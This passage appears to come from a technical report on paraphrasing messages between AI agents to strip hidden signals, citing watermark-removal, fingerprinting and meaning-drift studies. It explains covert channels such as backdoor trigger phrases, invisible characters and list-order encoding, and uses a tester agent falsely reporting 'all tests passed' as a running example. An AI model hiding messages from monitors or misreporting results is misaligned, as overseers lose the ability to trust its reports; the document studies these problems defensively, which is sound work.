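Roger and Greenblatt tested a paraphraser that comes close to minimal requisite fidelity for prose. They gave it both the user's question and the answer, and told it to keep only what was relevant to the question. This reduces M, and therefore the limit on how much can leak, but it also makes the paraphrase more like a summary, which could omit a warning that the user needed but had not asked about.

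An operator who designs the agents' messages can make them more like headers. Suppose the test report is a form with two entries, the number of failures in 100 tests and a recommendation to release or not. The form can be filled in 101 × 2 = 202 ways, so it can carry at most 7.7 bits, while a free-form answer contains hundreds. An ordinary program can write out the form in a standard layout, without a second model. But the tester can no longer report a problem the form has no entry for.

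### Strings, characters and layout

The trigger for a backdoor in the receiving model may be an exact phrase. If the phrase has ten ordinary words and each independently has a 60% chance of surviving a paraphrase, the whole phrase survives about 0.6% of the time. But if the trigger is a product name or an invoice number, the paraphraser will probably copy it, because the recipient needs it.

Text can also contain invisible characters that a model may process. A paraphraser that writes new sentences will seldom reproduce them, but if it copies a file name, it may copy any invisible characters in it. It is therefore worth running a simple filter to delete these characters before paraphrasing. The filter also needs less computation than a paraphraser and is less likely to change the meaning.

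Layout can also carry a signal. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat a story that Margaret Thatcher, annoyed by leaks from her cabinet in the 1980s, had word processors programmed to encode their identity in the spacing between words, so that a leaked document would reveal its source. Retyping the document would have removed the mark. A signal in the order of a list is harder to remove, because a paraphraser may well keep the order it was given. Four suppliers can be listed in 24 different orders, enough to encode 4.6 bits. Sorting the list alphabetically removes all 4.6 bits, but it also loses the ranking if the agent had listed the suppliers from best to worst.

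### Evidence from watermarks

Watermarks are the best-measured signal in word choice. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer puts into a model's text so that a detector can recognise the text's source. Token-level watermarks put this pattern in the choice of individual words or word fragments. The best-known scheme is KGW, which a team led by John Kirchenbauer published in 2023. At each step, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words. It makes the green words slightly more probable, and the detector uses the key to count them.

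If half of the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked text might contain 140, which is more than five standard deviations above that average. If a paraphraser replaces three-quarters of the tokens with its own, the expected excess drops from 40 to 10, or 1.4 standard deviations, which is below the threshold of about 2.3 for a 1% false-alarm rate. The loss can be greater in practice because the preceding words determine which words count as green, so a copied word may count as red once the words before it have changed.

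Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *PMARK*, using 500 samples from each of two collections, C4 (web pages) and BookSum (passages from books). Two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and OPT-1.3B, wrote the watermarked texts, and three other models paraphrased them. The table shows how many of the watermarked texts the detectors recognised when they wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts. SynthID is Google DeepMind's watermark, and UPV is another token-level scheme.

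| Watermark | Texts | Before | After Pegasus | After Parrot | After GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Mistral-7B, C4 | 100% | 85.6% | 79.2% | 54.2% |
| KGW | OPT-1.3B, BookSum | 100% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| SynthID | Mistral-7B, C4 | 99.8% | 47.0% | 31.4% | 7.4% |
| SynthID | OPT-1.3B, BookSum | 100% | 38.2% | 25.8% | 1.8% |
| UPV | Mistral-7B, C4 | 99.4% | 71.4% | 61.9% | 34.9% |
| UPV | OPT-1.3B, BookSum | 100% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 73.6% |

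GPT-3.5, the most capable of the three paraphrasers, removed the most in every row. In the second row, the detector recognised only about 1% of the texts afterwards, which is no better than guessing. But the results vary a great deal with the text. KGW almost disappeared from the BookSum texts that OPT-1.3B wrote, while the detector still recognised 51.4% of the same model's C4 texts after GPT-3.5 had reworded them. UPV survived best on those BookSum texts. An operator therefore can't assume that a removal rate measured on one kind of message applies to another.

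These rates can be converted into bits. If half of all texts carry the watermark, whether a text is marked is one bit of information. For KGW on the Mistral texts, the detector's verdict gave 0.96 of that bit before paraphrasing and 0.31 after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5. For SynthID, it fell from 0.95 to 0.02. The detector's full score can give more information than its verdict at one threshold. Even after GPT-3.5 paraphrased the texts, the KGW detector scored a marked text higher than an unmarked one 95.6% of the time. The meaning of these texts was not supposed to carry the watermark, so nearly all of the remaining signal must have come through copied words and phrases, the term that the simple inequality leaves out.

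More thorough paraphrasing removes more of a watermark's signal. *PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) tested this with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with separate settings for how many words it changes and how much it reorders them. KGW's detection rate, again with 1% false alarms, was 99.5% on the original text. With the amount of word replacement held constant, it fell to 47.5% with no reordering, 36% with a little and 31% with a lot. DAWA, a newer token-level scheme, fell from 99.5% to 4.5%, 4% and 2% at the same three settings. Replacing words one at a time was much less effective against KGW, which was still detected 73.5% and 68% of the time with two replacement models. So a paraphraser that restructures sentences should protect better than one that only swaps in synonyms.

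A watermark is quite a demanding test of paraphrasing, because it spreads a single bit over hundreds of words. The same paraphrase would do more damage to a hidden message that encodes one bit in each choice of synonym, because that message lacks this redundancy. But the designers of these watermarks did not adapt them to a particular paraphraser, and a sender with access to the paraphraser might adapt a hidden message to it.

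Ai and He also prove how well any watermark could survive a perfect paraphrase. They group texts into classes that share a meaning and let the rewriter replace a text with any other in its class. If the model's text falls into class k with probability pₖ, and the detector may wrongly accuse at most a share α of human texts, then the share of marked texts it must miss is at least

$$\sum_k \max(p_k - \alpha,\ 0)$$

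as long as the watermark doesn't change how often the model writes each text. For a message with two equally likely meanings, "release" and "don't release", and α = 1%, this is 2 × 0.49 = 98%, so no detector could recognise more than 2% of the marked messages. With 50 equally likely meanings the limit on recognition rises to 50%, and with 100 or more it disappears. Only a choice between meanings can carry a mark through a perfect paraphrase, which is why newer schemes, PASA and PMARK among them, tie the mark to the meaning of words or whole sentences.

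Paraphrasing an agent's messages removes any watermarks the operator relies on to trace them, along with any hostile signal, and may leave the paraphrasing model's own traces instead.

### Removing an abusive tone

The flagged wording is sometimes an open insult rather than a hidden signal. A customer-service model might give correct refund instructions in offensive language. Blocking the reply would leave the customer without an answer, but rewording it could keep the instructions. Researchers call this kind of rewording text detoxification. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) presents it as an alternative to deleting abusive posts on social media.

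A detoxified text must be less toxic than the original, keep its content, and read naturally. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) examines how to score these qualities, using native speakers' ratings of 20 systems in nine languages. A common automatic score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1, one for each quality, so a very polite tone can't make up for a changed meaning. But the number for naturalness measures how many short runs of characters the new text shares with a human-written version, which penalises good rewrites that use different words from that version. In five of the nine languages, including English, it had almost no correlation with native speakers' ratings of fluency. Measures that use neural networks did better, though how much better varied by language.

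The human-written versions take considerable work. For one Russian collection, one group of people rewrote toxic sentences, a second checked that the meaning was the same, and a third checked that the toxicity was gone. The organisers kept only the pairs that passed both checks with at least 90% agreement. Based on a 2025 shared task, the Tatoxa paper reports that automatic systems still fall well short of human rewriters, especially in languages with little training data, such as Tatar, which had the lowest scores.

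That task covered 15 languages but only explicit toxicity, which *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes as obscene or offensive words in a sentence that still has meaningful neutral content. "The damn build is broken again, you idiot" qualifies, because "The build is broken again" keeps what the reader needs. This rewrite does lose the original's contempt, and the operator's decision that the reader doesn't need it is a judgement about minimal requisite fidelity. "People like you should never have been hired" doesn't qualify, because it contains no offensive word and the insult is its whole content, so a faithful paraphrase would repeat the insult more politely.

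## Why meaning survives rewriting

A faithful paraphrase can preserve harms much worse than an insult, because some harms depend only on what a message says or does. The paraphrase says or does the same thing, so it causes the same harm.

### The argument and five cases

Let M(x) be the meaning of a message x. If a harm depends only on meaning, some function g gives the harm from the meaning alone. A faithful paraphrase y has the same meaning as x, so

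$$\text{harm}(y) = g(M(y)) = g(M(x)) = \text{harm}(x)$$

This holds for every message, so paraphrasing does not change the harm rate h. If a model writes a false report in 10% of draws, 10% of the paraphrased reports are also false, even after a second round of paraphrasing. The information inequality for paraphrases also becomes an equality, because a reader can recover the meaning from a faithful paraphrase. The paraphrase therefore reveals exactly as much about a secret as the meaning does.

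The conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt must be about whether the premises are true, which is easiest to judge case by case.

The tester's report that "all 100 tests passed" is false because three failed, and it remains false when paraphrased as "every one of the 100 tests succeeded". The paraphraser receives the report but not the test log, so it cannot detect the error. An operator could give it the log, but correcting the report would be editing rather than paraphrasing.

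Dangerous instructions work because of their steps, quantities and order. A paraphrase that keeps all three is as usable as the original. One that drops a quantity or swaps two steps may be safer, but only because the paraphraser made a mistake, and the same mistake would ruin harmless instructions. A paraphraser with safety training might refuse to reword the text. The refusal then provides the protection, and the paraphraser is acting as a second monitor with its own miss and false alarm rates.

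A slanted recommendation can consist entirely of true sentences. Suppose a purchasing agent recommends a supplier, mentions its low prices and leaves out its record of late deliveries. Rewording may turn "an unbeatable bargain" into "inexpensive", which removes a little of the slant. But the message doesn't mention the late deliveries, so the paraphraser can't add them.

An order to another agent takes effect once the agent understands it, so a paraphrase with the same meaning has the same effect. "Delete the test database before you start" and "before starting, remove the test database" lead to the same deletion. The exception is an order that works only in its exact wording, such as a trigger phrase for a backdoor.

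Code is the clearest case because its meaning can be defined exactly as what the program does on every input. A second model can rename the variables, reorder independent lines and replace one kind of loop with another without changing this behaviour. If the original program copies a password file to an outside address, a rewritten program with the same behaviour copies it too. Comments need separate treatment because they have no effect when the program runs, but an agent that reads the code may act on instructions in them.

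### Drift and persuasion

One objection is that real paraphrasers are not perfectly faithful. They change the meaning now and then, and some of those changes might remove harm. But random changes damage true messages as well as false ones. Suppose each report makes a claim that is either true or false, and the paraphraser accidentally reverses it with probability d. The share of false reports then changes from h to

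$$h(1-d) + (1-h)\,d = h + d\,(1-2h)$$

If 10% of reports are false (h = 0.1) and paraphrasing flips 5% of reports between true and false (d = 0.05), the false share rises to 14%. Of 1,000 reports, the paraphraser corrects 5 of the 100 false ones and makes 45 of the 900 true ones false. This kind of drift lowers the false share only if more than half of the reports were already false. The result is much the same if only flagged reports are paraphrased, because most flags are false alarms. If one flagged report in 63 is false, the same drift raises the false share from 1.6% to 6.4%.

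A slip in paraphrasing is even less likely to correct a false claim when the claim has more than two possible values. If the true number of failures is three and the report says zero, a slip could produce any number, and most of them are wrong. Drift therefore weakens the second premise, but an operator still has no reason to rely on drift.

The objection from persuasive wording is stronger, because the first premise is false for some harms. A fraudulent request for money may succeed through flattery and urgency, and a plain restatement would fool fewer people. Suppose 10% of readers would comply with the original and 4% with the plain version. Paraphrasing then prevents more than half of the harm. The remaining 4% comply because the request is still there.

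Much of a message's persuasive effect comes from its content. "Your account closes at noon" creates urgency by making a claim, and a faithful paraphrase has to keep that claim. It also has to keep a false statement about who sent the message. So the argument covers only the part of a persuasive message's effect that comes from what it asserts and asks for.

### Telling models apart after a rewrite

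To measure how much of an ordinary text consists of choices that survive paraphrasing, one can reword texts from several models and test whether a classifier can still tell which model wrote each one. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) uses the term "fingerprint" for the regularities that identify the model. A fingerprint is usually harmless and, unlike a watermark, unintended. It is a useful test because nobody designed it to survive rewriting.

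In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. They then had a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, paraphrase the answers, translate them into Chinese, or summarise each in one paragraph, and trained a new classifier on each kind of rewrite.

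| Text given to the classifier | Correct model named | Information about the model, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 2.1 bits |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 1.7 bits |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 1.7 bits |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 0.5 bits |
| Guessing | 20% | 0 bits |

The last column comes from Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information. With K equally likely models and an error rate e,

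$$I \;\ge\; \log_2 K - H(e) - e \log_2 (K-1)$$

where H(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the classifier is wrong. Naming one of five models takes 2.3 bits. Paraphrases therefore kept at least three-quarters of the information needed to identify the model, and summaries at least a fifth.

Each classifier was trained on rewritten texts, so it could learn which features survive GPT-4o mini's rewriting and ignore the rest. A classifier trained only on the originals might do worse. The scores are therefore good evidence of how much information remains, but they don't show that a reader new to these paraphrases would notice it.

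In one example from the paper, GPT-4o and Claude were asked how to cope with loneliness. GPT-4o gave eleven numbered suggestions, each with a heading and an explanation, and Claude gave seven groups of short bullet points. The paraphrase of GPT-4o's answer contains the same eleven suggestions in the same order, with "Volunteer" changed to "Volunteer Your Time". Keeping the meaning doesn't require adding or dropping suggestions, so the paraphrase preserves the original model's choices about what to include, how much to explain and what to put first. Models differ in these choices. Sun and colleagues had a language model describe the differences, and it characterised GPT-4o's answers as detailed, with plenty of background, and Claude's as brief and direct.

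Meaning may not account for all of the 91.4%, though. The paraphrase in the example also kept the numbered list and the bold headings. When every word was replaced by a placeholder, leaving only the formatting, a classifier still identified the right model 73.1% of the time. The paraphraser may also have copied some of the original phrases.

Two other results suggest that layout and copied phrases are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Accuracy was about the same for Chinese translations as for paraphrases, even though a translation contains almost none of the original English words. When the team told four smaller models to answer in plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. But translation keeps the layout, and the plain-text answers still have each model's wording, so neither test isolates meaning.

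*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which of eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1, had written an answer. Using answers to 799 prompts, the classifier identified the right model for 81.4% of the original answers and 71.9% of the paraphrases, where guessing would score 12.5%. Removing the formatting, punctuation, capital letters, and opening and closing words from the paraphrases lowered accuracy to 55.9%, still more than four times chance.

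Modarres and colleagues also tested different kinds of evidence separately. On paraphrases, a classifier that used only words and short runs of characters scored 68.2%, while one that used a numerical representation of the text's meaning scored 57.8%. Paraphrasing therefore left plenty of evidence in individual words, but that evidence is hard to classify as either content or style. If a model often recommends yoga, any faithful paraphrase will include the word "yoga" because it is part of the content. The representation of meaning also captures some formatting, since its accuracy fell when the team removed formatting from the text. These experiments show that a good deal of the information in content choices survives a rewrite, but they don't measure exactly how much.

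Resampling from the same model doesn't remove the model's fingerprint, because every draw comes from the same distribution. Sun and colleagues found that even changing the sampling method makes little difference. A classifier used to distinguish one model's outputs under two sampling methods was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Resampling from another model would replace the first model's fingerprint with the second's.

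### What a summary drops

Summarising removed far more of the fingerprint than paraphrasing because a summary keeps less of the meaning. The summary of GPT-4o's answer about loneliness still mentions all eleven suggestions, but it puts them in one paragraph and leaves out most of the explanations, including the mentions of phone calls and yoga. Each omitted detail reflected a choice that another model might not have made.

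Summarizing a reply quickly reduces the room for a hidden signal. Suppose a travel agent recommends ten of a city's twenty sights. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten, so the selection can carry up to about 17.5 bits. A summary that names only three sights can carry at most about 10.2 bits through its selection. A summary that says only that the city has enough to fill a weekend carries almost none, but it is of little use to anyone planning a trip.

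The classifier's 58.1% accuracy is still nearly three times the 20% expected from guessing, and weak evidence adds up over many messages. If its errors were independent and spread evenly over the other four models, its most common answer across ten summaries would be right about nine times in ten. Summarising every message between two agents therefore slows this kind of leak but doesn't stop it.

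When the harm is in the plain meaning, how much summarizing helps depends on where in the message the harm is. A summary of the false test report would almost certainly keep "all tests passed", since that is the main point. A slanted recommendation could become more slanted, because a summary tends to keep the recommendation and drop the reservations. Summarizing is most promising for dangerous instructions, because someone who learns only that a procedure involves heating two substances can't carry it out without the quantities and temperatures. But a summary also removes those details from a legitimate laboratory procedure, so an operator can use it only where the recipient doesn't need them.

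### Watermarks tied to meaning

Paraphrasing removes much of a token-level watermark. A sentence-level watermark depends on the meaning of whole sentences, so it should survive much better if paraphrasing preserves that meaning.

*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested SemStamp, an older sentence-level scheme, on passages generated from the openings of book excerpts. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector recognised 91% of the watermarked texts before any rewriting. It still recognised 71% and 74% after rewriting by two paraphrasers that work one sentence at a time, but only 22% after GPT-3.5 rewrote each text as a whole.

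The fall to 22% may not count against the argument, because Li and colleagues trace it to sentences that the stronger paraphraser had split or merged. Sentence boundaries are a matter of wording, since "the tests ran overnight and three failed" means the same as two shorter sentences. SemStamp's mark depended partly on these boundaries, so paraphrasing could damage it without changing what the text said. A scheme that Li and colleagues designed to handle such changes kept 67% of its marks in the same test.

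Later schemes do better. *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector recognised up to 90.2% of marked texts, at a stricter 1% false positive rate, after GPT-4.1-mini rewrote them with instructions to avoid the original words and phrases. That best result was for one model on the book collection. On web pages, the figure was between 73% and 77%.

*SEMFIELD* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) compares watermarks of both kinds. Small language models continued 500 news articles, and other models then rewrote these continuations. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that each detector recognised at a 1% false positive rate when Qwen3-1.7B was the writer. In the last column, a 27-billion-parameter model rewrote the whole text and avoided the original words where it could.

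| Watermark | Mark tied to | Before | After rewriting sentence by sentence | After rewriting the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Words | 99.6% | 80.4% | 10.6% |
| SynthID | Words | 99.8% | 59.2% | 11.2% |
| SemStamp | Sentence meaning | 98.2% | 72.4% | 8.8% |
| AliMark | Sentence meaning | 99.4% | 80.6% | 37.0% |
| SAMARK | Sentence meaning | 86.2% | 81.9% | 60.2% |
| SEMFIELD-PL | Sentence meaning | 99.6% | 94.6% | 76.0% |

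The rewriting that removed about nine-tenths of the word-based marks left most of the marks from the two newest meaning-based schemes. With the other two writing models, SAMARK kept 65% and 67% of its marks, and SEMFIELD-PL, one of the team's own two schemes, kept 66% and 69%. Each team finds that its own scheme is the best, so the exact ranking is somewhat doubtful. But SAMARK did well in a rival team's test, which is good evidence that a mark in the meaning can survive a rewrite that destroys one in the wording. SemStamp did no better than the word-based schemes, so a scheme that its designers call semantic may still depend on form.

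None of the schemes kept every mark. The rewriting model may have changed the meaning of some sentences, and these schemes represent meaning with numbers that can change even when the meaning doesn't. Marking the meaning also takes a lot of computation. With SAMARK, the model generates about 47 tokens for every one it keeps, because a sentence has fewer acceptable meanings than acceptable wordings.

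*Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reported that paraphrasing did not remove information carried by a model's choice of content. This limit applies both to developers who want a watermark to survive paraphrasing and to operators who paraphrase agents' messages to remove hidden signals.

### Repeated edits and the erasure theorem

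*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that seems to contradict all this. Under two assumptions, repeated edits can erase any watermark, whether it lies in the words or the meaning, while keeping the text as good as it was. This rules out what the paper calls a strong watermark, one that nobody with limited computing power can remove without clearly lowering the text's quality.

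The first assumption is that the editor can reliably judge how well a text answers the original prompt. The second is that a long enough series of small random edits, each with a reasonable chance of preserving quality, can turn any good answer into any other, and that the result fairly quickly stops depending on the starting text. Mathematicians call this second property mixing.

Under these assumptions, the proof is simple in outline. After enough edits, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers, and the pick has nothing to do with the watermark's secret key. A usable detector rarely flags texts that are independent of its key, because those would be false positives. If the false positive rate is α and the edited text is within ε of a truly random pick, then

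$$P(\text{mark still detected}) \;\le\; \alpha + \varepsilon$$

With both at 1%, the detector recognises at most 2% of the edited texts.

The theorem is compatible with the survival of meaning because the edits only have to preserve quality, which is a much looser requirement than preserving meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an essay. Someone who wants to remove the mark doesn't need to reword the original, since any essay that would earn the same grade will do. By the end of the process, the text may argue for a different conclusion from different evidence, so the original meaning is lost along with the mark. This is closer to resampling than to paraphrasing, because the result is a new answer to the same prompt.

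Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on three token-level watermarks in text from a small Llama model. For KGW, the average detection score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above normal to 1.6, just below the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 rated the quality of the text as only slightly lower.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol et al., 2025) tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote essays, news articles and stories with three different watermarks. The researchers then edited these texts in seven ways, from replacing single words to paraphrasing whole documents, with up to 1,000 steps for the smallest edits and 100 for the largest.

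To test mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them repeatedly, and asked a language model which of the two the edited text came from. If the edits had erased all trace of the starting point, the model would have been right half the time. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests. A stronger model then correctly answered all but four of the 53 failures, and a third model correctly answered those four. Retesting only the failures slightly inflates the final score of 100%, but the first model's result alone is far enough from chance to show that the edited texts had not mixed.

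The assumption about judging quality also failed. The team collected 795 human comparisons of edited texts with their originals and checked how well automatic judges agreed with them. The best judge scored 77.4% on a measure that combines missed and false detections. An editor who relies on such a judge accepts some bad edits and rejects some good ones, and these errors accumulate over hundreds of steps.

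As a result, the edits removed the watermark in only 26% of cases on average. When people compared a sample of these successes with the originals, they judged that quality had suffered in about 60% of them, so only about 10% of attempts removed the watermark and kept the quality. Results varied widely by watermark and type of edit. Editing one sentence at a time removed one of the three watermarks in 75% of cases, or 49% after human review, while word-by-word edits never removed one of the others.

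Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect a third problem, which they could not measure. Good answers may form separate groups that small edits can't connect, but the theorem needs a path between any two good answers on which every intermediate text is also good. Their example is turning the story of *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* one small edit at a time. Somewhere in the middle, the text would muddle the two plots, and a strict judge would reject it.

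These results don't refute the theorem, which applies only when its assumptions hold. More steps might eventually produce mixing, and better judges of quality would help. The human review was also small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and editing method. But text was still traceable to its origin after 100 rounds of whole-document paraphrasing, which took nearly six hours with one of the paraphrasers, at 213 seconds per round.

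More rounds of editing would be a poor remedy for a harmful message, even if they were free. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to prompts with only one good answer, such as a set of equations with a single solution. A test report is similar, because only one count of failures is correct. If the judge of quality can detect that "all tests passed" is false, it could have rejected the report before the first edit, and if it can't, nothing in the process makes the text more likely to become true.

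## What the rewriting model loses and adds

A paraphraser is also a language model, so the paraphrases it samples pick up its own patterns and can lose some of the original meaning. Both effects accumulate if an operator sends every message between two agents through the same paraphraser.

### A shared style

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) measured these habits on 300 personal stories from Reddit posts, transcribed oral histories and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three instructions: improve it while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or simply rewrite it. Van Nuenen then compared the rewrites with the originals on 13 measures of style, such as word length, punctuation and the use of "I".

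When told to improve the stories and keep their meaning, all three models moved each of the 13 measures in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Leaving out the word "improve" made little difference.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%, but most of the measures still shifted in the same direction. The request limited what the models added more than what they removed. For example, they used fewer long words than without the request, but cut first-person pronouns almost as much. The request sometimes backfired. Claude turned one plain account of cheering up a stranger into literary prose, with new lines such as "Something inside me shifted."

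The rewrites changed contractions like "can't" to "cannot", which loses nothing important in a software agent's test report. They also used fewer words like "because" and "therefore", even when the model was told to preserve voice. A paraphrased report might therefore mention a skipped test and a server failure without making clear that one caused the other.

The same smoothing helps to remove hidden signals. Van Nuenen used style alone to try to match each rewrite to its source among the 300 stories. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. GPT-5.4 also scored highest on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. An operator who picks the most faithful paraphraser may therefore leave the most of a hidden signal in place.

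### Hedges, numbers, legal terms and code

Automatic similarity scores compare whole texts, so they can easily miss a change from "may" to "is". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, half of which the team chose because they expressed uncertainty. Another model judged whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. In one example, the radiologist offered a lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause.

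Depending on the model, certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases and 24% to 38% of the radiological ones. Across these and other rewriting tasks, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. The exact rates are uncertain because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more confident, although the judging model matched the average human rating better than a typical person did. Certainty changed less often when models rewrote or summarised whole documents, in 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports.

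Better instructions helped a little. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty, the rate for scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty mainly made the models weaken claims about as often as they strengthened them. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 27% of radiology sentences, compared with 29% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

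Numbers survive paraphrasing better. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 benchmark questions paraphrased by a model that was told to keep every number. The numbers differed from the originals in only 13 questions (3.25%), and those 13 expressed equivalent quantities, such as "10 years" for "a decade". But the audit compared only which numbers appeared, so it would have missed two figures that had swapped places. The paraphraser can also do some of the arithmetic. In one question, someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them, and the paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3". In a test report, this kind of arithmetic could turn "97 of 100 tests passed" into "three tests failed", which is true but leaves out how many tests there were.

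Legal text has both problems, because changing one word can change its legal effect. If a paraphraser changes "must" to "may" in a clause about replacing faulty goods, the supplier's duty becomes an option. Contracts also rely on the exact wording of defined terms, so even a good synonym can break the link to the definition. There is less direct evidence for legal text, but *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) cites earlier work that found shifts in certainty in legal, clinical and scientific text. An operator could tell the paraphraser to copy defined terms exactly, but a sender could then signal through its choice of those terms.

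Code did well in a test of repeated editing, a harder task than paraphrasing, even though one wrong character can break a program. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger by category and then merging it again. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost an average of 25% of the content. Python was the only field where most models (17 of the 19) preserved at least 98%. Ordinary prose and specialised formats such as music notation did worse. Code is also easier to check, because the operator can run the same tests on the original and the rewritten program.

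### Checking a paraphrase

Another model can check a prose paraphrase by comparing it with the original. Kaliutau tested how well this works by planting one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, for example replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether each changed passage still meant the same as the original, then judged a version that kept the altered sentence but reworded everything around it. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the passage.

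| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The middle column is the most relevant because a real paraphrase changes nearly all the words, and its results are much worse than those in the first column. Some judges identified the change in meaning but still approved it. DeepSeek accepted one passage while describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The checklist, which instructed the judge to compare qualifications, negations, frequencies, scope and causes, removed most of these errors.

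It is less clear how many good paraphrases the checklist would reject. The harmless passages in the test differed from the source only by an added heading, yet GLM still rejected 10% of them when it had the checklist. The rewording also seems to have introduced other changes in 20 of the 24 passages that Kaliutau reviewed, so the checklist may have led some judges to reject a passage for something other than the planted change.

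If a paraphrase fails the check, the software can discard it and draw another, and the release formula for resampling then applies to the paraphraser. Suppose 40% of paraphrases change the meaning and the judge rejects 5% of good ones. If the judge misses 78% of the changes, 35% of the accepted paraphrases still change the meaning, compared with fewer than 1% if it misses 1% of them.

### Repeated rewriting

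Information passed along a chain of agents may be paraphrased many times. Whether the losses accumulate depends on the text. In the radiology experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

In other tests, too, the first paraphrase often caused most of the loss. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that similarity to the original drops at the first step and then mostly holds, with a slight tendency to alternate from one step to the next. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some chains of rewrites settle into short cycles like this, while others keep drifting. Once a chain settles, further rounds lose little meaning but probably remove little more of a hidden signal.

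Translation can drift much further. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver fined because his load of slabs fell on a passing car worth £50,000. When Llama 3.1 8B translated it through Thai, by the tenth round the text described a bus that was fined $50,000, and by the hundredth it described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock. Facts disappeared several times faster through Thai than through French. Newer and larger models would probably do better, but an operator who paraphrases by translation should choose the intermediate language carefully.

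A short test may not show which model will preserve more content over a long chain of rewrites. In the editing experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after two edits. After 20, GPT-5 had preserved 48% and Kimi 64%. When several agents need the same message, the operator can avoid some of the loss by paraphrasing the stored original each time instead of the previous paraphrase.

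### Reconstructing the original

Paraphrasing does not completely hide the original wording. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained a model to recover original texts from their paraphrases. Anyone with a paraphraser and a collection of texts can easily produce many training pairs. The team used Reddit comments and replies to them written by language models. Three small models paraphrased these texts, and a version of Mistral-7B learned to reverse the process.

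The table shows overlap with the original in short runs of words, measured on the BLEU scale, where 1 means identical. The last column gives the best score from 100 attempts. Picking the best attempt requires the original, so this score is an upper limit on what someone without the original could expect.

| Original text | Paraphrase | One reconstruction | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
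| Written by a person | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Written by a person, paraphrased by GPT-4 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

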